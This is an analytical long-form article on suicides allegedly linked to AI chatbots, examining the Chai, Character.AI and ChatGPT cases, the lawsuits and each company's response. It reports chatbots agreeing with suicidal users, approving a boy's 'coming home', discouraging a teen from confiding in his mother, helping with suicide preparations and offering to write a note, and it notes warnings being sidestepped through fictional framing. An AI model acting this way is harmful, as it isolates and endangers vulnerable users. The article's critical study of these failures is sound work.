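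Verheyden wrote that a very small part of six weeks of conversation could hardly prove a direct link to the death. He thought the excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre. This is a little too cautious, because asking a suicidal man why he hadn't acted sooner goes beyond failing to stop him. But Verheyden was right that evidence is missing. The family has kept medical details private, so nobody outside can judge how ill Pierre was. A grieving family has good reasons to do this, and their silence is not a sign that the details would have helped Chai.

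Outsiders also don't have the full log, the medical records or the date of death, and none of the press coverage cites an inquest or a judgment. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reported that Chai's default chatbot was called Eliza, but that a search for the name also brought up several user-made versions with different personalities. La Libre doesn't say which one Pierre used, so the chatbot's jealousy may have been written into its character or may have developed over the six weeks of conversation.

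### How the story hardened

The first error was in La Libre's introduction, which said that Eliza used "ChatGPT technology". It actually ran on a version of GPT-J, an open-source language model that EleutherAI built as an alternative to one of OpenAI's models. The Brussels Times also wrongly attributed the technology to OpenAI, and corrected this on 29 March. ChatGPT was four months old and widely covered in the news, so the mistake is understandable.

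Other changes made the chatbot seem more active than it is in the published lines. Claire said that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself, but in Inquirer's *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide*, the chatbot suggests it to him. Landymore's *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* says the chatbot repeatedly urged him to kill himself, and The Deep Dive's headline, *Popular AI Chatbot Convinces Man to Commit Suicide Over Climate Change Worries*, says it convinced him. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* also makes Pierre's condition more definite, stating that he had severe depression, which La Libre never says.

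The hardest distortion to spot combines genuine quotations. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) reports that Eliza encouraged Pierre to act on his suicidal thoughts to "join" it so they could live together in paradise. In La Libre, the word "join" comes from a question in the final exchange, while the line about paradise comes from a different passage, about whether he loved Eliza or Claire more. Euronews' combination of the two creates an explicit invitation to die that is not in the published log. Pierre may well have connected the lines the same way, but that would be his interpretation, not something the chatbot wrote.

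The chatbot, Eliza, can fairly be said to have encouraged Pierre in their final exchange, because it asked about his delay and his wish to join it and never objected. But no published line shows that anything it wrote convinced him to die. La Libre's reporting supports a narrower account, in which Pierre was already isolated and frightened when he began confiding in a chatbot that agreed with nearly everything he said, including when he talked about dying. The reporting doesn't establish whether his suicidal thoughts began before he started talking to Eliza.

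### What Chai's app allowed, and what the company changed

Chai Research, the Californian start-up behind the app, claimed five million users at the time, although De Standaard reported that it had only a handful of employees. Chai had trained GPT-J further on conversations and human feedback. Co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His admission concerns the product's design and does not establish what caused Pierre's death.

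The app also gave the people who wrote its characters a reason to keep users talking. According to Dewitte and De Ketelaere, Chai ranked the most popular chatbots by user engagement and average conversation length. A man who talked to one all day would have helped its ranking.

De Standaard's reporters tested the app by creating a new chatbot persona and pretending to be depressed. The persona tried to cheer them up a few times, then encouraged suicide, and the app never directed them to a helpline. The test suggests that Chai had no working safeguard for suicidal users in March 2023, which fits the two accounts of Pierre's log. It is poor evidence of what his Eliza wrote, because the journalists built the persona and led the conversation.

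The reporters sent Rialan a screenshot. He replied that the chatbots were meant to be friends, that Chai never intended to harm anyone and that its very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that told users who mentioned suicide to contact an aid organisation. He said it had been live since Monday, the day before La Libre's article appeared. His co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the team had worked around the clock on the feature as soon as it heard about the death. If a team that small could add a help message within days, Chai could almost certainly have had one before Pierre joined, though it is unclear whether he would have followed it.

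Even with the warning, the updated app still produced very harmful content about suicide in Vice's tests if a user explicitly asked for help to die. Someone in Pierre's position might therefore have seen a helpline message beneath a reply that encouraged suicide.

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the family and called the death a grave precedent. Two formal complaints to Belgian authorities followed, but neither was a lawsuit over the death. The first was the data protection complaint of 15 April 2023. The second, Safe AI Companion Collective's *Klacht met betrekking tot de chatbots aangeboden door Chai Research Corp* (2023), dated 3 June, asked the economy ministry to investigate whether Chai had broken Belgian product safety law. It alleges that the chatbot contributed to a suicide by encouraging suicidal thoughts and actions instead of referring the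 user to help. This allegation is based on press coverage, and the complaint contains no new evidence about Pierre.

Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven who helped to bring the complaints, objected to how Chai had responded. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, he argues that companies patch such dangers one at a time under pressure from the media or regulators, when they should have assessed them before release. The Safe AI Companion Collective lists both complaints on its website but gives no outcome for either.

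Later evidence from Australia supports Dewitte's criticism. In October 2025 the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai and three competitors to describe the safeguards they had in place between July and September of that year. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm (a category that includes suicide) in their messages. Chai may have removed the help text of 2023, or the text may have stopped working as the company described.

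Chai told the regulator that when it flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a different model trained to tell the user so. Such a reply breaks the pattern of agreement in Pierre's log, but it doesn't direct a suicidal person to other help. Chai also reported having the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on trust and safety, and said it was rolling out a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm.

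## What happened in the Character.AI cases?

Far more of Sewell Setzer III's conversations are public than of Pierre's because Sewell's mother sued. Sewell, who lived in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after talking to personas on Character.AI for ten months. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) against the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked. The complaint includes screenshots of chats, lines from Sewell's journal and parts of a police report.

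In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The ruling repeated much of this account, but the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and made no findings of fact. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The quoted messages are probably genuine, but their effect on Sewell is still only alleged.

### Ten months with "Dany"

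Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked to many personas, including a teacher and a self-described licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*. His favourite was Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. According to the complaint, several personas sent him sexualised messages even though he had mentioned his age in chats. In one exchange, the Dany persona asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain the interest of other women.

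The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat* relays a New York Times description of Dany as a supportive listener who gave good advice, "rarely broke character and always texted back". In his journal, Sewell listed things he was grateful for, including his life, not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys. The chats may have comforted him while cutting him off from other people.

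It is unclear how much of the romance came from the persona's writer and how much from the underlying model. For the complaint, a tester created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, and within a few exchanges she did. The plaintiff chose which tests to print, so this is weak evidence about Dany. It does suggest that an instruction in a character's description to keep her distance from a child might not have worked.

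Sewell's parents noticed a change within two months of his joining Character.AI. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team. Over the following months, his school cited him six times for lateness and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. His parents found him a tutor and a therapist, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Late in 2023, he started spending his snack money on the app's $9.99 monthly subscription.

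Garcia's lawyers argue that the app caused this decline. The timing fits, and late nights on a phone would explain the lateness and the sleeping in class. But the account of his earlier life comes from what his grieving parents remember, and he might have spent more time with the chatbot because he was already withdrawing for some other reason.

### Diagnoses, discipline and the missing phone

Sewell saw a therapist five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, suspected social media as a cause, and advised him to spend less time on it. *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* attributes both conditions to his dependence on Character.AI. The therapist did not know he used it, so the diagnoses show that he was unwell by then but don't establish the cause.

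On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell got into trouble for talking back to a teacher and told the teacher he wanted to get kicked out of school. His parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He seemed to his mother to be coping, but he wrote in his journal that day that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about Dany, and that he would do anything to be with her again. Garcia learned after his death that he had tried to reach the app on her Kindle and work computer.

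While searching for the phone, he came across lethal means that an adult had put away at home. Police found that the household had complied with state law. This access could have mattered as much as anything the chatbot wrote, because people are more likely to survive a short crisis when nothing lethal is within reach.

The confiscation of Sewell's phone is harder to classify. An argument at school followed by a punishment at home is an ordinary precipitating factor, with or without Character.AI. But his journal is about losing Dany, and hardly anyone would write that way about losing a phone. If his attachment to the chatbot turned a routine punishment into a crisis, the app contributed to the stress of that week before the last conversation began.

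### What the chatbot had written about suicide

Dany had discouraged Sewell from harming himself at least once. In an exchange reproduced by The Christian Post, Sewell wrote that he wanted to be free from the world and from himself. The chatbot told him not to talk like that and added, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." He replied that maybe they could die together. Chail's and Pierre's companions had both gone along with the idea of being together after death, but in this excerpt Sewell raises it himself, after the chatbot has objected.

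*Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, includes as an attachment the May 2025 order, which quotes another exchange. Sewell promises Dany that he won't do something, "just for you", and says he will keep living and trying to get back to her. The order doesn't quote the message he was answering, but it was probably a plea not to harm himself. He asks her not to hurt herself either. The chatbot promises, then asks for his loyalty.

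These replies resemble the ones in which Sarai begged Chail not to die. They appeal to the romance and give the boy a reason to live that depends on the chatbot. That may still have protected him for a while. But none of the published replies refers him to a person who could help, and Garcia told the senators that the chatbot never did.

The complaint also describes a much worse conversation, in which Dany kept returning to suicide after Sewell had mentioned it and asked whether he had a plan. A counsellor might ask the same question, but to get him help. When Sewell expressed a doubt, the chatbot dismissed it. That reply is a clearer example of a chatbot weakening a restraint than anything in the final exchange, but the press has paid it less attention.

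Neither the order nor the complaint gives dates for these conversations, so we can't tell whether Dany's replies became more dangerous over time or alternated between more and less dangerous. Character.AI also let users rewrite a chatbot's replies, which were then labeled "edited", and some of Sewell's chats carry that label. Any reply he rewrote would be evidence of what he wanted to hear, but Garcia concedes in the complaint that she can't tell whether the originals were more or less harmful.

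### What did "come home" mean?

On 28 February Sewell found his phone, went into the bathroom and opened the app. He promised Dany that he would come home to her. The chatbot said that it loved him too and asked him to come home as soon as possible. He asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" It replied, "Please do, my sweet king." ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* repeats the complaint's claim that he killed himself seconds later. Garcia told the Senate that she found him minutes later.

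In the lines that the court quoted, Sewell uses the phrase first and the chatbot repeats it, though either of them may have introduced it in an earlier conversation. Popular retellings instead describe the chatbot as summoning him.

"Home" has at least four possible meanings here. It could mean the chat, since he had been without his phone for five days. Within the story, it could mean the queen's castle, where she would naturally ask her absent king to return. It could refer to "shifting", an online practice in which people try to move their minds into a fictional world. Tech Justice Law, one of two organisations representing his parents, alleges that the app repeatedly steered him back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions. It could also mean dying in order to be with her.

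His parents' lawyers read the exchange in the last of these senses because of its context. Sewell had talked to the same persona about suicide and about dying together, and had described his world as cruel. On this reading, the company's software already had all the information needed to identify his meaning, and a product sold to children should have stopped the scene.

A sceptic would first note that the last reply mentions neither death nor harm. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play predicts that software continuing a love story will reply this way, whatever the user privately means. The sceptic can also point to the earlier promise, in which Sewell connected getting back to Dany with staying alive. The published record doesn't show whether the earlier talk of suicide was in the prompt when the model produced the last reply. If it wasn't, Sewell's message would have looked like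 a question about whether to come back.

The sceptic is probably right about the software, but it is much harder to believe that Sewell meant something harmless, given what he did next. Whether the reply pushed him depends on how he understood it, and a reader can take a sentence as permission even if it is innocent as dialogue. A missing memory also does little to excuse the company, because a persona that retains a boy's pet names but not his suicidal thoughts is badly designed.

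If only seconds passed after the chatbot's last reply, Sewell must have prepared before he read it, so the reply didn't give him the intention. It could have settled a last hesitation, though. He asked a question rather than announcing what he was going to do, much as Chail asked whether he could go early, and both chatbots approved. There is some reason to think that a different answer would have made a difference, because Sewell had once promised to go on living for Dany's sake. His mother was in the house, and a reply asking him to wait and fetch her might have delayed him, though nobody can show that it would have.

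The four famous lines may not be the whole last conversation. In September 2025 the parents' lawyers told the court about another message that Sewell sent to the persona minutes before his death, and called it the most significant evidence to date. Its text is blacked out in the public version of the filing. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read it because Character Technologies claimed such messages as trade secrets. If Sewell wrote plainly that he was about to die, the argument over "home" would matter much less. But the filing doesn't make clear whether the message came before or after the chatbot's last reply, or whether the chatbot answered it.

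### Juliana Peralta and Hero

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, nearly four months before Sewell. She was an honour-roll student who loved art. According to her parents' lawsuit, as reported in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), she felt isolated when she began confiding in Hero, a chatbot based on a character from the video game *Omori*. They talked daily for three months, according to the AI Incident Database's *Juliana Peralta*.

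The chatbot Hero offered the teenager empathy and loyalty, according to Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide*. She told it about her suicidal thoughts. According to KnowTechie's *Character AI faces third wrongful death lawsuit*, the central claim is that Hero tried to comfort her but did not alert a responsible adult. Her parents' lawyers also accuse the company of designing chatbots that drew children into sexualised conversations, and she reportedly had such conversations with other personas on the app.

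Her parents told CBS News that she had mild anxiety but was doing well, and that she grew distant in the few months before her death. She was talking with Hero during those months, so the timing cannot establish whether the conversations made her withdraw or her withdrawal led her to them. She had also lost touch with her friends before she started confiding in Hero, so isolation was at least part of the reason she used the app.

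The parents sued on 16 September 2025, almost two years after she died. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents them, filed their case together with two others brought on behalf of children who survived. Like Garcia's, the parents' allegations are untested.

### How the two cases differ

Unlike Sewell's case, which depends on interpreting an ambiguous phrase, Juliana's depends on what should happen when a child says outright that she is thinking of suicide. The claim could succeed even if Hero said nothing cruel, because a sympathetic reply every evening could keep a 13-year-old talking to software about something her parents urgently needed to know.

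Detection would also have been easier, because a filter that might miss the meaning of "come home" would very likely catch a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. The technique was not new, since Chai had added its help message several months before Juliana began confiding in Hero.

Alerting an adult is a bigger step than showing a helpline number. The company would need a parent's contact details, would sometimes raise a false alarm, and might lead some children to stop confiding in anything. These drawbacks matter less for a 13-year-old than for the adults whose privacy Kindroid's founder was defending. Juliana's parents had noticed her distance without knowing its cause, and they would probably have acted on a warning. This gives her family a fairly plausible but-for argument that doesn't depend on proving that a particular sentence pushed her.

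The Setzer case has the stronger evidence of direct influence. In one reply, the chatbot dismissed a doubt he expressed, and in another, moments before his suicide, it approved of his "coming home". The case also has more alternative explanations, including two diagnoses, a punishment and access to a means of suicide.

Both children reportedly filled notebook pages with the same phrase about how they would "shift", though they lived in different states and talked to different personas. Character.AI's chatbots may have promoted the idea, as Sewell's lawyers suggest. But shifting also has a following elsewhere online, and each child could have learned about it there and brought it to the app.

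### What Character.AI said and changed

Character.AI has said little publicly. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company's hearts went out to the families and that "we have always prioritized safety for all users". In court, the company argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech. Shazeer left for Google in August 2024. In a filing a year later, he repeated his sympathy for Sewell's parents but maintained that they could not hold him liable for harm the app allegedly caused. None of these statements explains why Dany answered as it did or what safeguards were running the night Sewell died.

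The company's changes came in stages:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| About July 2024 | Apple's App Store rating rises from 12+ to 17+ |
| After Garcia sued | The company removes Dany and several related personas |
| December 2024 | A separate model for under-18s, filters on what users write and what chatbots answer, a notice after an hour of continuous use, clearer disclaimers that characters are not real |
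| 25 November 2025 | Under-18s can no longer create or talk to chatbots, though they can reread old chats and make videos and images |

Character.AI introduced its separate model for teenagers more than two years after the app's public launch and two months after the first lawsuit over a death. These dates are hard to reconcile with the word "always" in the spokesperson's statement.

A little evidence suggests that the early steps had some effect. After the rating changed, children under 17 left one-star reviews saying they could no longer get in, according to *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. After the December changes, users complained that the chatbots had become too restricted and had lost their personality. These complaints show that the product changed for some people, but not whether any child in danger got help sooner.

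No published figures appear to show how many minors the November 2025 restriction kept out, how many moved to other companion apps, or whether fewer came to harm. There is reason for caution, because a ban relies on age checks that can catch a teenager as determined as Sewell. When his parents took his devices away, he looked for old ones, and he once borrowed his mother's computer and opened a new email account to start a new profile.

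The ban could also have hurt some of the users it was meant to protect. Sewell's journal suggests that five days without Dany were agonising for him, and in November 2025 every teenager who was attached to a companion on the platform lost it on the same day. They had about four weeks' notice and could keep their old conversations, which may have softened the loss. The company was still right to stop running romances with children, and its own staff were best placed to measure how the withdrawal affected them.

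Adults can still chat with the same kind of persona. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company, alleging that characters claimed to be licensed doctors. The allegation resembles the one about Sewell's "licensed" therapist. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October, citing high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Forty attorneys general asked that any sale protect users' data, which may include the chat logs Garcia has been trying to read.

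## What do the ChatGPT teenage suicide lawsuits allege, and what does OpenAI answer?

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, rather than a persona like Dany or Hero, and at first he mostly asked it about homework. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a *First Amended Complaint*, in which they put more weight on the claim that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards.

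OpenAI filed its answer in the Raine case on 25 November. Character.AI settled before trial and has said little in public, so this is the first of these cases in which a company has disputed the facts in detail, though no court has tested either side's account.

### From homework to confidant

In September 2024 Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar, university admissions and the rules for new drivers. He was thinking of studying medicine and becoming a psychiatrist. Late that autumn, according to Edelson PC, he asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and grandmother had died recently. The chatbot explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. When it asked what still mattered to him, he said he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out.

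In December he told the chatbot that he found it calming to know he could end his life. It answered that he was not alone and that many anxious people had similar thoughts. The complaint alleges that by January 2025 it was discussing suicide methods with him in detail. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. That month he told it, "You're my only friend, to be honest", according to transcripts his family gave to Tuquero (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

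The complaint describes Adam as a happy boy whom the chatbot drew away from his family. Press reports add that he had lost his place on the basketball team and had switched to online schooling after a bowel condition worsened. Both setbacks could have made him more isolated, and schooling at home also left him more time with the chatbot.

### Four attempts in two weeks

The complaint describes four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. ChatGPT's replies before and during this period were mixed. On 10 March, when Adam asked if it would consider him suicidal, it said he was describing suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". After the third attempt, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention.

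Other replies discouraged him from turning to his family. After the second attempt, Adam went up to his mother, hoping she would notice an injury, then told the chatbot that she hadn't said anything. The chatbot, which had already advised him on hiding the injury, replied that his pain was invisible to "the one person who should be paying attention", and added, "You're not invisible to me." In another exchange, it told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

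On 27 March Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. According to Edelson PC, the chatbot answered that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. The chatbot asked him not to, writing, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

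This exchange may matter more than anything ChatGPT wrote on Adam's last night. Two weeks before he died, Adam was asking to be stopped and had a plan to make that happen. If he had followed it, his parents would probably have learned that he was in danger.

OpenAI could point out that telling a suicidal person to keep dangerous things out of reach is sound advice. The complaint omits words from the reply between the request and the sentence about "this space", and the missing text might give safety as the reason for the request or tell him to speak to somebody. In a later reply, the chatbot offered to think through who might be safest to tell, but it also offered to keep the matter "just us". Even on a generous reading, the chatbot was presenting itself as an alternative to his family.

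### The last days

Adam had told ChatGPT that he planned to die in August. On 7 April he said that he wanted to go to the first day of school and perhaps see if anything changed. The chatbot replied that this made "complete sense". He died four days later.

The four-month gap matters to whether anything finally prompted him to act, because in that time his family or a doctor could have intervened, or his mood could have changed. But he had attempted suicide only three days before he talked about waiting for school, so the August date was not a firm commitment. The printed excerpts don't explain why he abandoned it.

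In another April exchange, Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. The chatbot replied that this didn't mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The previous autumn, Adam had given his love for his family as his reason for living. The reply is therefore good evidence that a chatbot argued against a reason he had for not killing himself, and is more explicit than Eliza's claim that Pierre's family were dead. There is less evidence that the argument worked, because the complaint doesn't show how Adam answered.

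The complaint also gives two dates for this exchange: five days before Adam's death in one passage, and the early morning of 10 April, the day before he died, in another. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, placed it later still, saying that in Adam's last hours ChatGPT gave him a "pep talk" and then offered to write the note, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a copy of an NBC News report. The offer is disturbing whenever it came, but it would be much stronger evidence that ChatGPT gave Adam a final push if it came in his last hours.

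According to the complaint, Adam showed ChatGPT his preparations in the early hours of 11 April and asked a practical question about them, which it answered. When he made his purpose plain, ChatGPT acknowledged that it understood, gave further technical confirmation, and told him that his wish to die did not come from weakness.

But a later part of the same complaint quotes more of the chatbot's final message, including a passage asking Adam to talk about what he was feeling "before you lean into anything final". The lawyers, Edelson PC, treat these words as a device to keep him engaged. The words could equally be an attempt to delay him, and leaving them out of the main account makes the message look worse than it was. Even so, the chatbot had just given practical help to someone it had recognised as suicidal, and the quoted lines don't direct him to anyone else.

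### What did OpenAI's systems detect?

Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported the complaint's most widely repeated figures. The complaint alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates the probability that a message contains harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

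The six-to-one ratio is weak evidence against ChatGPT by itself. The count mixes warnings with encouragement, since a referral to a suicide helpline would normally include the word "suicide". ChatGPT's replies are also usually much longer than the messages they answer.

The flags are more useful because they concern what OpenAI could have known. According to Edelson PC, 181 messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but OpenAI never ended a conversation. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that Adam was 16.

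The complaint describes these scores as a record that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But the family's lawyers could have produced them later by running the messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers, and the complaint doesn't explain which happened. In either case, the scores show that OpenAI's technology could have recognised the danger. If OpenAI had them while Adam was alive, it also ignored months of automatic warnings.

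The software gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%, so no warning appeared. A person who had read even the previous day's messages would have known what the photograph meant. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have assessed whole conversations instead of single items.

### Did OpenAI weaken its safeguards?

In guidelines from July 2022, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for several kinds of inappropriate content, including self-harm. OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model that Adam used. In the Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation".

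On 12 February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its rulebook's list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, which required the model to take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm. The rulebook still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the replies Adam received appear to have broken even the revised rules.

Edelson PC claims that the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The rule's text, as reproduced in the complaint, covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Someone who says he is lonely and thinks about dying is not asking for such content. A flat refusal might also have felt like a rejection, though it would have been much safer than answering Adam's questions about methods.

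In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a third option, in which ChatGPT responds to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and can't provide the support needed, then directs the user to someone they trust or to 988. ChatGPT would stop acting as a confidant while still acknowledging what the person said. A model instructed never to quit the conversation could remain a confidant for months, even if every reply included a helpline number.

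The complaint links the February revision to a sharp rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing is weak evidence that the revision caused the rise, because his condition was worsening over the same weeks. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him by January, so the May 2024 version might have started those discussions, but the February revision could not have.

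The complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI says the model passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss.

Both could be true if the tests were too short to find the problem. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's August 2025 technical report on a later model, GPT-5, which included scores for GPT-4o. On a self-harm category, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent a single prompt but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The two sets of prompts may have differed in difficulty, so length might not explain the whole drop. Still, a single-prompt test is weak evidence of how a model will treat a boy who has confided in it for months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

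The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025 and then withdrew, after Adam had died. GPT-4o may have been sycophantic before the update too, as his conversations suggest, but the admission doesn't prove it.

### OpenAI's five points

OpenAI argues that the full chats show Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It first says that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The amended complaint also quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so ChatGPT almost certainly did not give him the idea of suicide.

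But his history doesn't show that he would have died that April without the chatbot. If the two sides' accounts are right, he lived with these thoughts for about five years, and all four attempts described in the complaint were in his last three weeks. Something seems to have changed that spring. ChatGPT is one possible explanation, along with his health, his isolation and an illness that may have been getting worse anyway.

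Second, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). A Washington Post analysis found 74 warnings, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure includes advice to talk to someone Adam trusted, which may explain the difference. Adam's family accepts in the complaint that the chatbot repeatedly suggested help, and his father saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chat after his son's death, according to the Oman Observer.

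The number of referrals matters less than what happened after each one. The complaint alleges that the chatbot often gave Adam crisis resources and then, when he pressed, the information he had asked for. A warning followed by that information does very little to interrupt the conversation. If ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals, then it also detected a possible danger more than 100 times, and OpenAI had built in no stronger response than repeating the advice.

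OpenAI's third point is that Adam said he had obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and a website. If so, ChatGPT's practical help may not have been a but-for cause, since he could have acted on what he already knew. This argument is weaker against the allegation that ChatGPT looked at his own preparations and answered questions about them, because a website offers only general information. The argument would be stronger if the other AI platform had also given him that kind of help.

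OpenAI's fourth point is that Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored his cries for help. The complaint includes one such moment, when he hoped his mother would notice his injury. But a silent gesture is easy to miss, and the log contains only his account of it. The people around him may have tried to respond in ways he didn't recognise or report.

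This argument could also hurt OpenAI. Someone who has just tried and failed to get help needs encouragement to ask again, more plainly, or to ask someone else. ChatGPT allegedly advised Adam to stop confiding in his mother. If he had been reaching out as often as OpenAI says, he was probably willing to accept help from a person, which makes that advice more harmful.

Finally, OpenAI argues that Adam broke the terms of use. According to 1001rss, the terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections. Adam got around some warnings by presenting his questions as fiction. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had first mentioned fiction as an acceptable reason for asking, which would make it harder to call this misuse.

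OpenAI's terms of use might affect whether it is liable, but they explain almost nothing about why Adam died. A contract clause is unlikely to deter a boy who is planning his own death, and OpenAI evidently foresaw that some users would be in his position, since it wrote the clause.

### Is the full log public?

OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal in November 2025. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, which need more context. A 17 December update says the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest. Later that month, the Washington Post reported that the full conversations in the ChatGPT cases were still not public (quoted in Currier, 2025). Adam's complete log does not appear to have been made public since.

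Each side has therefore chosen which parts outsiders can read. The family's lawyers have gone further than OpenAI, giving transcripts to one news organisation and an analysis of the account to another. Full publication would settle several of the factual disputes, though it could also expose readers at risk to dangerous material:

| Disputed matter | What the full log could show | What it could not show |
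|---|---|---|
| Earlier suicidal thoughts | What Adam wrote about them, and when | Whether he had told anyone before he used ChatGPT |
| Referrals to help | The number, the wording and what ChatGPT wrote next | Whether he ever called a helpline |
| Information from elsewhere | What he already knew when he asked | Everything he had read on other sites |
| Cries for help | When he reported them and how ChatGPT answered | What the other people saw or did |
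| Getting round warnings | Who first suggested a fictional purpose | Whether OpenAI had known about this weakness |
| The August date | Whether a reply came just before he changed his plan | Whether he would have waited without it |

### Amaurie Lacey and Mathias Habib

Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, died by suicide in June 2025, less than two months after Adam. His family's lawsuit was one of seven filed against OpenAI that November. The lawsuits accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o without enough attention to safety. Amaurie's family alleges that ChatGPT made him dependent and depressed, then gave him information about how to end his life.

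The pattern resembles Adam's, but much less of Amaurie's conversation is public. The Lacey complaint also alleges that the chatbot caused Amaurie's depression, while Adam's suicidal thoughts clearly came first. A dated log would help test that claim only if it showed what Amaurie was like before he became dependent on ChatGPT. Without that, it is unclear whether his decline was a result of the conversations or a reason for them, as in Sewell Setzer's case.

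Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died on 22 April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that he was happy and healthy, had no history of mental health problems, and for nearly three years used ChatGPT only occasionally, for things like homework, cameras and hiking routes. They say that in January he decided to read *Meditations*, by the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death.

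At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later. His parents say OpenAI never alerted them or the authorities.

If these allegations held, Mathias's case would matter more than any of the others, because his family describes no earlier crisis and says the conversations created the danger. Chail, Pierre, Sewell, Juliana and Adam all showed signs of vulnerability or isolation that had other causes, so the central question about them is whether a chatbot worsened an existing crisis.

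The failure to interrupt is also easier to judge because 23 days was ample time for a warning to reach his parents, who lived in the same house. But the gap makes it less likely that the 30 March reply was itself a final push, and the messages he and the chatbot exchanged between then and his death matter a great deal.

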